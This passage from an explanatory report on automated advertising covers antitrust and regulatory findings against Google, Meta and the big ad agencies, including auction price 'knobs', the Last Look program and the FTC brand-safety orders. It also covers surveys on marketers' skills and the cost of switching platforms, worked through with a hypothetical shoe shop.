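The FTC pursued the agencies that buy ads for many clients, first imposing conditions on Omnicom and IPG when they merged in 2025. In April 2026, the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of using GARM and an American trade group to agree on a common minimum standard for brand safety. Sites that the industry labeled as misinformation fell below the standard and risked losing their advertising. The FTC argued that agencies should compete by offering clients different brand safety rules, and that a shared rule also punished unpopular political opinions. All three agencies settled. After Havas later accepted a similar order, the FTC noted that all of the "Big Six" agencies were under such limits.

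A court approved the orders, but no court tested the accusations at trial. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's media-buying arm, states that the company admits no wrongdoing. It runs for ten years, with a monitor for the first five, and applies to media buying in the US. Its main rules are:

- The agency may not agree with other agencies to limit business with a publisher over its news or political commentary.
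- It may not direct clients' ads with lists based on political viewpoint, a third party's journalistic standards or commitment to diversity.
- It may use such a list if a client expressly asks for it, but may not offer that client's list to another client.
- Lists that exclude fraudulent content remain legal.

If the shoe shop used this agency, it could still refuse to advertise on sites it considered misinformation, but it would have to say so itself. Unilever can pay people to compile a list of those sites, but the shop may not know how to start one. The order doesn't cover purchases made by demand-side platforms, and it lets the agency keep working with technology companies whatever content policies they adopt on their own. The companies that run the software could therefore end up making more of the decisions.

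NewsGuard, which rates news sites and licenses exclusion lists, argues that the government is the one suppressing speech. It sued the FTC in February 2026. Its lawyers at FIRE, a free-speech group, say that the agency retaliated against NewsGuard for its perceived views and wrote the Omnicom condition to shut out its ratings. The FTC's complaint alleges that firms such as NewsGuard used the misinformation label to take money away from disfavored opinions. (Ahmad and colleagues relied partly on NewsGuard's ratings, so anyone who rejects the ratings will also doubt the study's exposure figures.)

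After the agencies settled, the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's documents. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that a judge refused to block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. Judges at an appeal hearing in October 2026 also pressed NewsGuard on how the FTC had harmed it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

### Did the boycotts work?

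The boycotts got advertisers controls they had lacked, such as account-wide exclusions on Google and an outside audit at Facebook. The publicity seems to have mattered more than the amount of money withdrawn. Google lost little and changed its rules within days, while X lost about half its ad revenue and sued advertisers. It's also hard to separate the advertisers' influence from that of governments. The week Havas withdrew, a British parliamentary committee accused Google, Facebook and Twitter of failing to act on hate speech.

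A boycott is also a crude way to control software, because it rejects a whole platform while the software chooses one impression at a time. Most advertisers eventually came back. Procter & Gamble used the threat of leaving more effectively. It stopped advertising on YouTube in 2017 and returned a year later with a list of fewer than 10,000 approved channels, down from about three million. People again decided where its ads could run, without needing an agreement with anyone else, and the software still chose the viewers and the price within those channels. An advertiser that uses an inclusion list gives up cheap impressions elsewhere and has to keep the list up to date, but the large cuts at JPMorgan Chase and General Motors suggest that the lost reach may not matter much.

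The scandals can't show whether placements have become safer since 2017, because the number of reports depends on how many people are looking and how easily they can see the ads. A journalist can open a YouTube video but can't scroll through a stranger's Facebook feed. A random sample of impressions would give a better answer, but the platforms control access to the data needed to draw it. YouTube and Meta have both reported that more than 99% of the impressions they measured met brand safety standards. In a campaign with 10 million impressions, almost 100,000 could still fail to meet them.

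## Court records and official inquiries: how platforms used their position

Platforms can refuse to share data with researchers, but a court can order them to hand over internal documents and order their staff to testify. The antitrust cases against Google have therefore produced some of the best evidence on how a platform treats buyers whose bids it controls.

### The seller's conflict of interest

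When the shoe shop advertises on Google search, Google owns the ad space, writes the auction rules, chooses the shop's bids and reports how many sales followed. Meta does the same on Facebook. Google should try to get the shop a low price because it is the shop's bidding agent, but it is also the seller and earns more when the price is high. As the three-block example showed, the seller can raise its prices without pushing the shop's average cost above its target.

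Ad platforms have no general legal duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for a client's order, as US stockbrokers do. But they have a commercial reason to bid sensibly, since advertisers who lose money eventually stop buying. The conflict of interest therefore doesn't prove that a platform overcharges. The court evidence shows how far Google could raise prices before advertisers left.

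### Price changes inside the search auction

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text ads through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The lawsuit was about those contracts, but Mehta also examined Google's ad auction because a company that can raise prices without losing customers probably has monopoly power. He didn't rule that Google's price increases were themselves illegal.

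Google's staff called the settings that affect prices "knobs" or "tunings". Trial slides from the US Department of Justice quote Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's ads business, confirming under oath that Google could use these settings to affect the price of search ads. The department chose which testimony to put in the slides, but Google's lawyers could question the same witnesses, and Judge Mehta heard both sides before he reached similar conclusions.

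One of these tools was called squashing. Suppose Google ranks ads by the bid times the predicted click rate. The shoe shop bids $2 and has a click rate of 10%, so its score is 20 cents. A rival also bids $2 but has a click rate of 5%. Squashing raises the rival's click rate in the calculation, which makes the contest look closer:

| | Without squashing | With squashing |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's bid | $2.00 | $2.00 |
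| Rival's click rate, as used in the ranking | 5% | 7% |
| Rival's score | 10 cents | 14 cents |
| Shop's score | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Shop pays per click | $1.00 | $1.40 |

The shop still wins but pays 40% more, even though nobody has changed a bid. If one click in 20 leads to a sale, its cost per sale rises from $20 to $28, well within its target. Squashing can have a legitimate purpose, because predictions are uncertain and the rival's ad may be better than predicted. But it also lets Google raise prices without any new demand for the ads.

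Another tool sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when their scores were close. An advertiser who wanted to be sure of the top position had to bid more to widen the gap.

### Why advertisers didn't notice

Mehta returned to these findings in his remedies ruling of 2 September, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He wrote that Google had intentionally raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations in the auction, or "noise".

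Dischler testified in 2023 that changes to the auction had sometimes raised prices by 5% for a typical advertiser, and perhaps by 10% for some searches. If the shop's average price per click normally moves by 10% from week to week, the shop can't detect a 5% increase from its bills. But ten successive increases of 5% would raise the price by 63%.

Mehta also found that Google had reduced advertisers' control over which auctions they entered. When it removed the opt-out from looser keyword matching in 2014, more advertisers entered each auction, an effect known as thickening. Suppose the shop is the highest bidder for "leather boots" and pays $1.40, just enough to beat the runner-up. If Google adds a seller of snow boots that bids $1.80 and has an equally good ad, the shop still wins but pays $1.80. An extra bidder can raise the winner's price but never lower it.

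Mehta saw Google's 2020 decision to leave low-volume searches out of its reports as another sign of the company's power. He described Google as a monopolist unconcerned about advertisers' loss of autonomy.

### What the search remedies gave advertisers

The Justice Department and the states asked for four measures to help advertisers. Mehta granted a version of one:

| Proposal | Decision | Main reason |
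|---|---|---|
| Data on each individual ad shown or clicked, going back 18 months | Refused | It went far beyond what Google had removed, with little evidence that it would increase competition |
| A keyword setting that matches only the exact search | Refused | A decade had passed, and no advertiser testified to a current need |
| The right to export all campaign data in real time | Refused | It had no connection to the findings against Google |
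| Disclosure of changes to the ad auction | Granted in narrower form | Google had used unannounced changes to raise prices |

Mehta accepted that more data would benefit advertisers. But an antitrust remedy has to restore competition, and he had found that advertisers divide their money between search engines roughly according to market share. Better reports might help the shoe shop check Google's work without leading it to move any money to Bing.

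Google argued that automated bidding had largely made the exact-match setting unnecessary, since the software bids very little for searches such as "boot repairs". Kinshuk Jerath, the enforcers' marketing expert, replied that keywords determine which searches an ad can match, while automated bidding determines the price. An exact-match keyword would therefore protect the shop even if Google's prediction were wrong. But Jerath claimed only that the setting would be "useful", and Mehta wanted evidence that it would increase competition. Advertisers therefore have to rely on the seller's software for something they once controlled themselves.

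The disclosure rule also has limits. A Google executive testified that reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year. Mehta therefore told the enforcers and a technical committee to decide which changes Google must report, such as those expected to raise a typical advertiser's price by more than some percentage. If the threshold were 5% and applied to each change separately, Google could raise prices by 4% three times, or 12.5% in total, without reporting anything.

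Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025 and explained its terms that day in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The two sides still disagree about what it requires. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google accused the enforcers of demanding measures beyond the court's order.

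The appeals had changed nothing for advertisers by early December 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the appeals court to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others. If they win, advertisers might eventually get a stronger rival to Google, but that wouldn't by itself restore the exact-match setting or the missing data.

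### First Look and Last Look

A second US case concerned the open web, where Google owns a widely used ad server (DFP), an exchange (AdX) and buying tools. The federal government and 17 states accused Google of monopolizing three advertising technology markets and tying its products together, according to the April 2025 ruling (*Memorandum Opinion*, FindLaw). Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google on ad servers, exchanges and the tie between DFP and AdX. The plaintiffs failed to prove their claim about the third market, tools for advertisers.

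Two of the programs in the case, First Look and Last Look, gave AdX an advantage over other exchanges. First Look worked roughly like this, with prices per 1,000 impressions and no fees:

1. A reader opens a newspaper article. DFP has a record that a rival exchange has paid an average of $2 for this kind of space.
2. DFP asks AdX for a live bid of at least $2.
3. One buyer on AdX wants the space and gets it for $2.
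4. DFP never asks the rival exchange, where an airline would have paid $5 for this particular reader.

The newspaper loses $3, and the airline loses an impression it valued more than the winner did.

Publishers responded with header bidding, in which code on the page collects live bids from several exchanges before DFP makes its choice. Last Look then gave AdX a different advantage:

1. The airline values the impression at $6 and bids $4 in a first-price auction on a rival exchange.
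2. DFP passes the $4 to AdX as the price to beat.
3. A hotel on AdX values the impression at $4.50, so it wins for just over $4.
4. The airline can't raise its bid.

If the hotel had bid without knowing the airline's price, it might have offered $3.50 and lost. With Last Look, AdX buyers could win at the lowest possible price whenever they valued the space at more than the best outside bid.

An advertiser using Google's tools could benefit from Last Look on a given impression. This immediately hurt publishers, rival exchanges and the advertisers who bought through those exchanges. Weak competition between exchanges also let AdX keep a fee of about 20% for years, which left publishers with less of every buyer's money.

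Google ended Last Look in 2019, when it moved to first-price auctions. At the same time it introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Some publishers had set higher minimums for AdX to offset Google's advantages.

### A US court and the European Commission disagree

On 2 September 2026, Brinkema ordered Google to change how its ad technology operates but refused to make it sell AdX. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she also rejected a proposal to make DFP's auction logic open source. Open code would have let outsiders check for another Last Look themselves, but they will have to rely on a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee.

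*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), which is critical of the decision, describes the order's main requirements. DFP must work with other exchanges in the same way as with AdX and share real-time auction data with them. Publishers will no longer have to use AdX to reach advertisers who buy through Google Ads, Google's most widely used buying tool. The order lasts six years; the plaintiffs had asked for 15.

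Google Ads is also barred from steering bids toward Google's own exchange and ad server, unless advertisers instruct it to do so to meet their return goals. This exception could be important because a target return closely resembles such an instruction. If the monitor accepts it as one, Google's software would decide whether favoring Google's exchange serves the advertiser's target. Montoya reports that the judge left DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, out of the orders on data sharing and interoperability.

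The Justice Department praised the changes but left open the possibility of appealing the refusal to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Publishers are also suing Google in New York. In October they argued that Google's own appeal was no reason to delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

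The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over similar conduct in September 2025. It found that DFP had sent AdX the best rival bid in advance, as in the Last Look example. It also found that Google's buying tools had favored AdX when placing bids, which is direct official evidence that a seller's buying agent favored the seller's own business. The finding covers Google Ads and also DV360, a tool that the main US remedies leave out.

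The Commission and Brinkema also disagree about the solution. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the Commission maintains that only selling part of the business would fix the problem. A sale would remove the incentive to favor AdX, whereas rules of conduct would leave it in place and depend on someone noticing violations. Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and risky. The plaintiffs had no committed buyer, though interested companies had testified that they couldn't commit before examining the business.

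### What British advertisers could check

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in its 2020 study that advertisers often couldn't judge what they were getting from Google and Facebook. Advertisers and agencies complained that the platforms were assessing their own performance. Outside measurement firms often had to use data the platforms supplied, because they couldn't freely run their own code on the platforms' pages.

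The CMA has legal powers to demand data, so it could make a comparison that no advertiser could. It found that Google's price per click was 30% to 40% higher than Bing's for the same search terms. This is consistent with market power but doesn't prove that advertisers were overpaying. If Google's clicks were also 35% more likely to lead to a sale, the cost per sale would be about the same on both search engines.

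An official inquiry like this covers a wider range of practices than a lawsuit. A court hears evidence on the conduct someone chose to challenge, usually years later, and the parties choose which documents and witnesses to present. A practice that nobody suspected, or that broke no law, may never come up. The search case shows in detail how Google could raise prices, but provides no comparable record on Amazon or Meta.

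### Meta's audience estimates and scam ads

Meta faces a class action, *DZ Reserve v. Meta*, filed in 2018, over the estimate it shows advertisers, before they buy, of how many people an ad could reach. The plaintiffs allege that the estimate was inflated because it counted accounts, including duplicates and fakes, as if each were a different person. For some groups, Meta's estimates were higher than the census count.

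Suppose Meta tells the shoe shop that 50,000 people nearby fit its campaign. The shop buys 100,000 impressions, expecting each person to see the ad about twice. If those 50,000 are accounts belonging to only 40,000 people, each person sees it two and a half times on average. Meta delivered every impression it charged for, but the shop might have chosen a smaller budget if it had known the actual number of people.

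A Facebook product manager called the resulting income "revenue we should have never made" in an internal message made public in the case. Meta argued that the figure was only an estimate for planning and didn't determine what advertisers were charged. In 2024, a federal appeals court let advertisers seek damages as a group, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's challenge in January 2025. Neither decision settled whether Meta had misled advertisers.

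In November 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% likelihood of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices as a penalty. In early 2025, according to Reuters, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. In December, Reuters reported that Meta had attributed about 19% of its 2024 advertising revenue from China to ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

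The penalty also affects honest advertisers. Suppose an impression is worth 4 cents to the shoe shop, 2 cents to a furniture seller and 5 cents to a suspected scammer. If the penalty cuts the scammer's effective bid to 3 cents, the shop wins and pays 3 cents. If Meta had banned the scammer, the shop would have paid 2 cents. Meta can therefore earn more by letting the scammer bid, even when the scammer loses.

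Meta said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. It also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months. No court has tested the documents, and readers can't tell what the rest of Meta's files contain. But the estimates came from Meta's staff, who had much better data than any outsider.

### The platforms' defenses

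Google and Meta argue that the price of a click or an impression is the wrong measure, because better targeting makes each one more valuable. This can be true. If the shoe shop's price per click rises from $1.40 to $1.75 while the share of clickers who buy rises from 4% to 5.5%, its cost per sale falls from $35 to about $32.

But the defense explains some price increases better than others. Better predictions can explain why an advertiser willingly bids more, but not an increase from squashing, which raises the price of the same click. A falling cost per sale also doesn't show how the platform and the advertiser divided the gain. In the example, better matching alone would have cut the cost to about $25, so the higher price offset more than half of the improvement. And if the sales counted are those attributed to the ads, the ads may not have caused all of the gain.

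The other defense is that advertisers stay because the ads are profitable. On appeal in the search case, Google maintains that it won through "competition on the merits", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Continued spending is good evidence that many advertisers expect to profit, and large companies have the staff and experiments to check whether they do, but it is weaker evidence that the price is competitive. Even with no switching costs, the shoe shop would keep buying at $40 a sale because it has $45 to spend, although stronger competition might have brought the price down to $25.

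## Surveys and work records: skill, dependence and the cost of leaving

An advertiser that suspects it is overpaying can take its money elsewhere if it knows another way to buy ads and can afford to switch. Critics of automated buying claim that staff have lost their skills, that advertisers no longer understand their results, and that leaving costs too much. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. The owner of the shoe shop may never have set a bid by hand and may understand little of what her account shows, yet she could move her budget from Google to Meta next week.

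Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Staff lose skills (deskilling) | Buyers get worse at a task, such as finding a fault in a campaign, after years of automation, while similar buyers who kept working by hand do not |
| Advertisers no longer understand their results | Their predictions of what a change will do are further from measured results than they used to be |
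| Advertisers can't afford to leave (lock-in) | Dissatisfied advertisers stay with a platform because of the cost of moving, although a rival would serve them better afterward |

Most of the published evidence comes from surveys in which marketers describe their own work. Companies that sell advertising software paid for many of these surveys.

### Skill, and the work that changed

No study appears to have measured ad buyers' skill before and after automation. It is reasonable to suspect that buyers have lost some skill, since people who stop doing a task usually get worse at it, but the size of any loss is unknown.

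The harm also depends on which skill is lost. If software sets keyword bids better than a person does, the shop loses little when its staff forget how. Forgetting what a normal day looks like could do more harm. To recognize the overspending on Meta in early 2024, for example, a buyer had to know what an impression usually costs. Researchers could test this ability by giving buyers accounts with planted errors, such as a purchase counted twice, and timing how long the buyers take to find them.

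Many advertisers had no such skill to lose. *Partners, Competitors, Frenemies* (Kininmonth and Lobato, 2023) cites an estimate by Australia's competition regulator that 90,000 to 100,000 Australian customers used Google Ads in 2020 and spent about 2,000 to 3,000 Australian dollars each, too little to justify hiring a media buyer. Kininmonth and Lobato interviewed 24 senior Australian advertising professionals in 2019 and 2020. One who worked with Google's tools every day said you could teach an eight-year-old to use them, and an executive of a small agency said openly that it had built its business around the platforms. Before automation, small advertisers either paid someone else to advertise for them or didn't advertise at all.

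Among professionals, the work changed more than the number of jobs, at least at first. Digiday's *Unsolved mysteries*, written around 2016, reports that an analyst told a room of media buyers in 2009 that they were "doomed". Seven years later, the large agencies still employed thousands. Buyers spent less time on the phone sending out orders and more on analysis, planning and setting up campaigns themselves. The president of one agency with 105 staff said he had fewer people buying media but more people overall, partly because the agency needed staff to work out how to buy on new platforms such as Snapchat.

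Preparing data has become a larger part of the job. If the software learns from reported sales, an error in the reports affects every bid. Search Engine Journal's *Merchant Center Expands, Google Clarifies Smart Bidding, State Of PPC Report* concludes from Google's recent advice that accurate conversion tracking and sales values now matter more than a gradual move from manual to automated bidding.

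Staffing figures are hard to interpret. The *State of PPC* surveys people who manage pay-per-click advertising, mostly on Google. In a podcast about the 2026 edition, Smarter Ecommerce's *State of PPC 2026*, the host says that teams managing more than $1 million a month work with 20% fewer people, but doesn't say compared with what. A smaller team could also be more skilled. Agencies, meanwhile, have reasons to keep staff they don't need. Digiday's sources said that contracts often set the fee by the number of people on the account, and in the 2026 survey one agency in five still charged by the hour. An agency paid this way earns less when its staff get faster.

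Forecasts can't substitute for the missing evidence. *Why Traders Are (Still) The Future Of Programmatic In An AI-Driven World*, a sponsored article in AdExchanger, cites a 2023 Forrester prediction that automation could replace 33,000 agency jobs by 2030, with AI directly responsible for up to a third of them.

There is better evidence that marketers are slow to learn new skills. Duke University's CMO Survey found in 2026 that companies were adopting AI faster than they were preparing for it. In a survey of search marketing by the Medill Spiegel Research Center (2026), 76% of marketers rated AI very or extremely effective, but only 48% rated themselves very proficient or expert. The proficiency ratings are self-assessments, and failing to learn a new tool is a different problem from losing existing skills.

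### Ten hours a week by hand

Automation does not seem to have freed much of buyers' time. DoubleVerify, a verification firm, surveyed 2,020 marketing decision-makers in 25 countries in February 2026. *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that half used outside AI tools for bidding, up from 42% a year earlier, but manual adjustments took an average of 9 hours and 58 minutes a week, compared with 10 hours and 12 minutes before. These adjustments include changing bids, moving budgets and resetting performance thresholds (DoubleVerify, 2025).

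The average fell by only 14 minutes, but the people who adopted the tools may have saved much more. Only eight more marketers in every 100 used the tools than the year before. If those eight had each saved three hours a week and nobody else's work had changed, the average would have fallen by 14 minutes. The figures are also consistent with the tools saving no time at all. To find out which is true, DoubleVerify would have to follow the same people before and after they adopted a tool.

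Marketers' plans were a poor predictor of adoption. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify study reveals marketers spend 10 hours weekly on manual tasks* (2025) reports that another 49% of marketers in the earlier survey intended to start using outside bidding tools.

DoubleVerify sells bidding software, so it benefits from a report that shows rising adoption and a lot of remaining manual work. Rijo points out that the report doesn't define a decision-maker by job, company size or budget, separate brands from agencies, or give the number of people who answered the bidding questions. Its margin of error of 2.2 percentage points accounts for random sampling error, but not for differences between the two years in who its online panels recruited.

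Ten hours a week suggests that buyers still intervene, but those who spend that time adjusting targets get little practice in setting bids.

### Comfort, control and understanding

StackAdapt, which runs a buying tool for the open web, asked marketers how much authority they would give AI. Rijo (2026), in *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*, gives the results:

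| What the AI does | Share who are comfortable |
|---|---|
| Recommends actions, and people decide | 90% |
| Prepares actions for a person to approve | 89% |
| Acts within rules that people set | 78% |
| Acts on its own once it has proved its performance | 50% |

Rijo thinks the drop at the end suggests that marketers are less concerned about accuracy than about who answers for the outcome. That's plausible, but they could also doubt that past performance will last, or fear for their jobs. Only 6% said they almost always act on ad platforms' recommendations. When asked why they ignore them, 42% said the recommendations seemed generic or irrelevant, and 12% said they seemed timed to increase spending.

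Marketers may buy more automation than they say they are comfortable with. Target-cost bidding already acts within rules that people set, and Performance Max goes further, so some of the 50% who didn't endorse autonomy may be paying for something close to it. StackAdapt sells automation, so it has an interest in learning and advertising what makes buyers trust automation. The research firm NewtonX surveyed 500 of the respondents, and the other 187 were StackAdapt's own clients. *The AI Delegation Gap report*, StackAdapt's public summary, gives the combined total without the wording of the questions or separate results for clients.

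The *State of PPC* survey had 1,306 respondents. Search Engine Roundtable's *Survey Says PPC Is Getting Harder* reports that 53% found the work harder than two years earlier and 16% found it easier. Among those who found it harder, 62% blamed less insight from the platforms and 43% blamed less control, or about 33% and 23% of all respondents.

Several of the survey's sponsors sell software or services for managing Google ads, so they gain if advertisers think Google's own tools are not enough. But two of them acknowledged the survey's weaknesses. Frederick Vallaeys, who runs Optmyzr, said the respondents were mostly experts, the group most likely to resent losing control. Wijnand Meijer of TrueClicks, who led the survey, said "harder" could refer to running the campaigns or to reaching the client's goals, and rising prices make those goals harder to reach even if the software is simple.

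Forty-eight percent of respondents complained that Performance Max lacks detailed controls, yet 65% of its users were satisfied with the results. A buyer can reasonably like the results and still want to choose the placements, though the account may also overstate the results that satisfy the buyer.

None of this evidence measures how well advertisers understand automated bidding. *Online Ad Procurement in Non-stationary Autobidding Worlds* (2023) describes automated bidding as a black box that makes it hard to work out what a different setting would have produced. Suppose the shoe shop lowers its target cost from $40 to $36 on Monday and sales fall by 15% that week. The software may have cut its bids too far, a rival may have started a sale, or Google may have changed the auction. With manual bidding, the shop would at least know what it had bid.

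But the claim that advertisers no longer understand their results assumes that they once did. Even at eBay, which had its own bidding software, a conventional analysis had badly overstated the return on search ads. The survey by Ahmad and colleagues comes closest to testing advertisers' understanding, and it found that few executives knew their companies' ads had run on misinformation sites. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, so it doesn't show a decline.

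### How leaving becomes expensive

A platform doesn't need a long contract to make a customer reluctant to leave. For the shoe shop, the cost builds up roughly like this:

1. The shop's website reports every sale to Google, and the bidding software learns which searchers buy boots.
2. The learning accumulates. Google's product managers say that a new campaign can draw on data from the whole account, so the shop's second campaign starts with an advantage over its first.
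3. The shop can download its reports and keep its customer list, but it can't take the trained bidding model to Meta.
4. At Meta, the software has to learn which of its users want the shop's boots. It already knows a great deal about those users, and the shop can upload its customer list, so it doesn't start from nothing.
5. The shop could avoid a learning period by bidding by hand, but the platforms have removed some of the manual settings, and the shop may have nobody who knows how to use the rest.
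6. When the shop compares the two platforms, it relies on Google's count of sales for one and Meta's for the other. If a customer clicks an ad on each, both may claim the sale.

*Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it*, by Google, says Google's software can take up to about 50 conversions or three conversion cycles to adjust to a new goal. A conversion cycle is the time from click to sale, so if people buy boots two weeks after clicking an ad, three cycles last six weeks. Past campaign data can shorten the adjustment. *Facebook Ads Learning Phase*, by Lebesgue, a company that sells marketing software, says Meta's learning phase usually ends after about 50 conversions in seven days.

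Advertisers lose less from changes within a platform than they often fear. Google says that changing a target doesn't reset what its software has learned about the account. Smartly, which makes software for running Meta campaigns, calls Meta's "learning" label largely cosmetic. But Felix Dueler, who runs an agency, said in reply to Google's advice about new campaigns that starting them with a cost or return target had usually brought his clients very little traffic at first.

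The measurement problem may be harder to escape than the learning period. In the *State of PPC*, 62% of respondents used no outside tools for analysis or optimization and relied on Google's own interface and editing software. A director at a media-buying agency told Kininmonth and Lobato that closed platforms stopped the agency from measuring a campaign's overall reach. Another interviewee, at an advertising technology startup that hoped to sell an alternative, was less worried because no client would believe a platform's assessment of its own performance.

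### What a month of relearning would cost the shoe shop

Suppose the shop moves its whole $10,000 a month from Google to Meta. It normally gets 250 sales at an advertising cost of $40 each and has $45 from each sale to cover that cost, so it makes $1,250. For simplicity, assume the ads cause all 250 sales, each customer buys once, and learning takes a month.

The main uncertainty is how much more a sale costs during that month. *How the Meta Learning Phase Works* (2026), by the marketing agency 27Five, puts the increase at 20% to 50% but gives no source. Lebesgue quotes Meta's statement that costs are usually worse during learning, but in its own customer data they were about 10% lower. This doesn't show that learning adds no cost, because the customers spent almost five times as much on campaigns that had finished learning, and extra spending tends to buy more expensive sales. Lebesgue's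 figures are also inconsistent. It reports a cost of $45 per customer during learning, but dividing spending by conversions gives about $29.

| Cost per sale during the month | Sales | Profit or loss after ads | Compared with a normal month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 (10% lower) | 278 | $2,510 profit | $1,260 better |
| $48 (20% higher) | 208 | $640 loss | $1,890 worse |
| $60 (50% higher) | 167 | $2,485 loss | $3,735 worse |

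If someone also spends 20 hours making the move, at $40 an hour, that adds $800. The total cost in the two bad cases would be about $2,700 or $4,500, which is two to four months' profit from the shop's ads.

That cost would be worth paying for a better platform. If Meta's cost per sale settled at $36, the shop would make $1,260 more each month than on Google and recover the money in two to four months. If it settled at $44, the shop would make about $1,000 less each month than on Google and would not recover the cost of switching. Not knowing in advance which will happen may deter the shop more than the learning period does.

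A trial at $2,000 a month and $40 a sale would bring the shop about 12 sales a week, far below the 50 a week that Meta's software needs to finish learning. Even the full $10,000 would bring only 48 a week, at $48 each. A cautious shop could therefore reject Meta based on a test that never got past the learning phase.

Coming back should be cheaper because the shop's old campaigns would still be in its Google account, and Google says data from previous campaigns speeds up learning, though data from before a long absence might be less useful.

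Larger advertisers usually have accounts on several platforms already, so they can move money without starting again. Lebesgue reports that a budget increase of more than 20% restarts learning on Meta. An advertiser that limits each increase to 20% can double its budget in four steps.

### Leaving and coming back

Some advertisers leave, as in the boycotts of YouTube and X. The best-known were big brands that could advertise in many other places, so their leaving is weak evidence that a shop could leave a platform that brings in most of its customers.

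More often, advertisers stay on the platform but use its most automated products less. In the *State of PPC*, 37% of respondents ran Performance Max alongside Google's older standard Shopping campaigns, and 17% gave Performance Max only a product list, to push it toward shopping ads. Vallaeys said he was seeing more people return to the older campaign types, though he called this anecdotal. Smarter Ecommerce's Mike Ryan, the podcast's host, said Performance Max had been stagnating as advertisers shifted back. Neither said how much money had moved, and both their companies serve advertisers who want more control than Google offers.

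This kind of exit depends on Google, which could retire standard Shopping campaigns as it is retiring Dynamic Search Ads. It is also incomplete, because an advertiser can return to a standard campaign and still leave the bids to the software. But leaving seems to have some influence. Google's *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* (2025) credits advertisers' feedback for recent improvements and announces more control over which age groups and genders the campaigns reach.

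Businesses can also leave an outside vendor by taking its work in-house. In the Medill Spiegel Research Center's survey, 43% of organizations had reduced their reliance on outside vendors as they adopted AI, and 28% had increased it. But a business that drops its agency and relies on Google's suggestions becomes more dependent on Google. Replacing the platform's bidding software gives a business more independence, and half of DoubleVerify's respondents said they used an outside tool for at least some of their bidding. The travel company loveholidays did the opposite and replaced its own bidding system with Google's.

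Advertisers who stay aren't necessarily locked in. A US judge found that Google could raise the price of search ads without losing many customers. That could be because leaving is difficult or because advertisers have no good alternative. Most people who search for boots use Google, so the shoe shop would probably keep most of its search budget there even if Bing's software were already fully trained.
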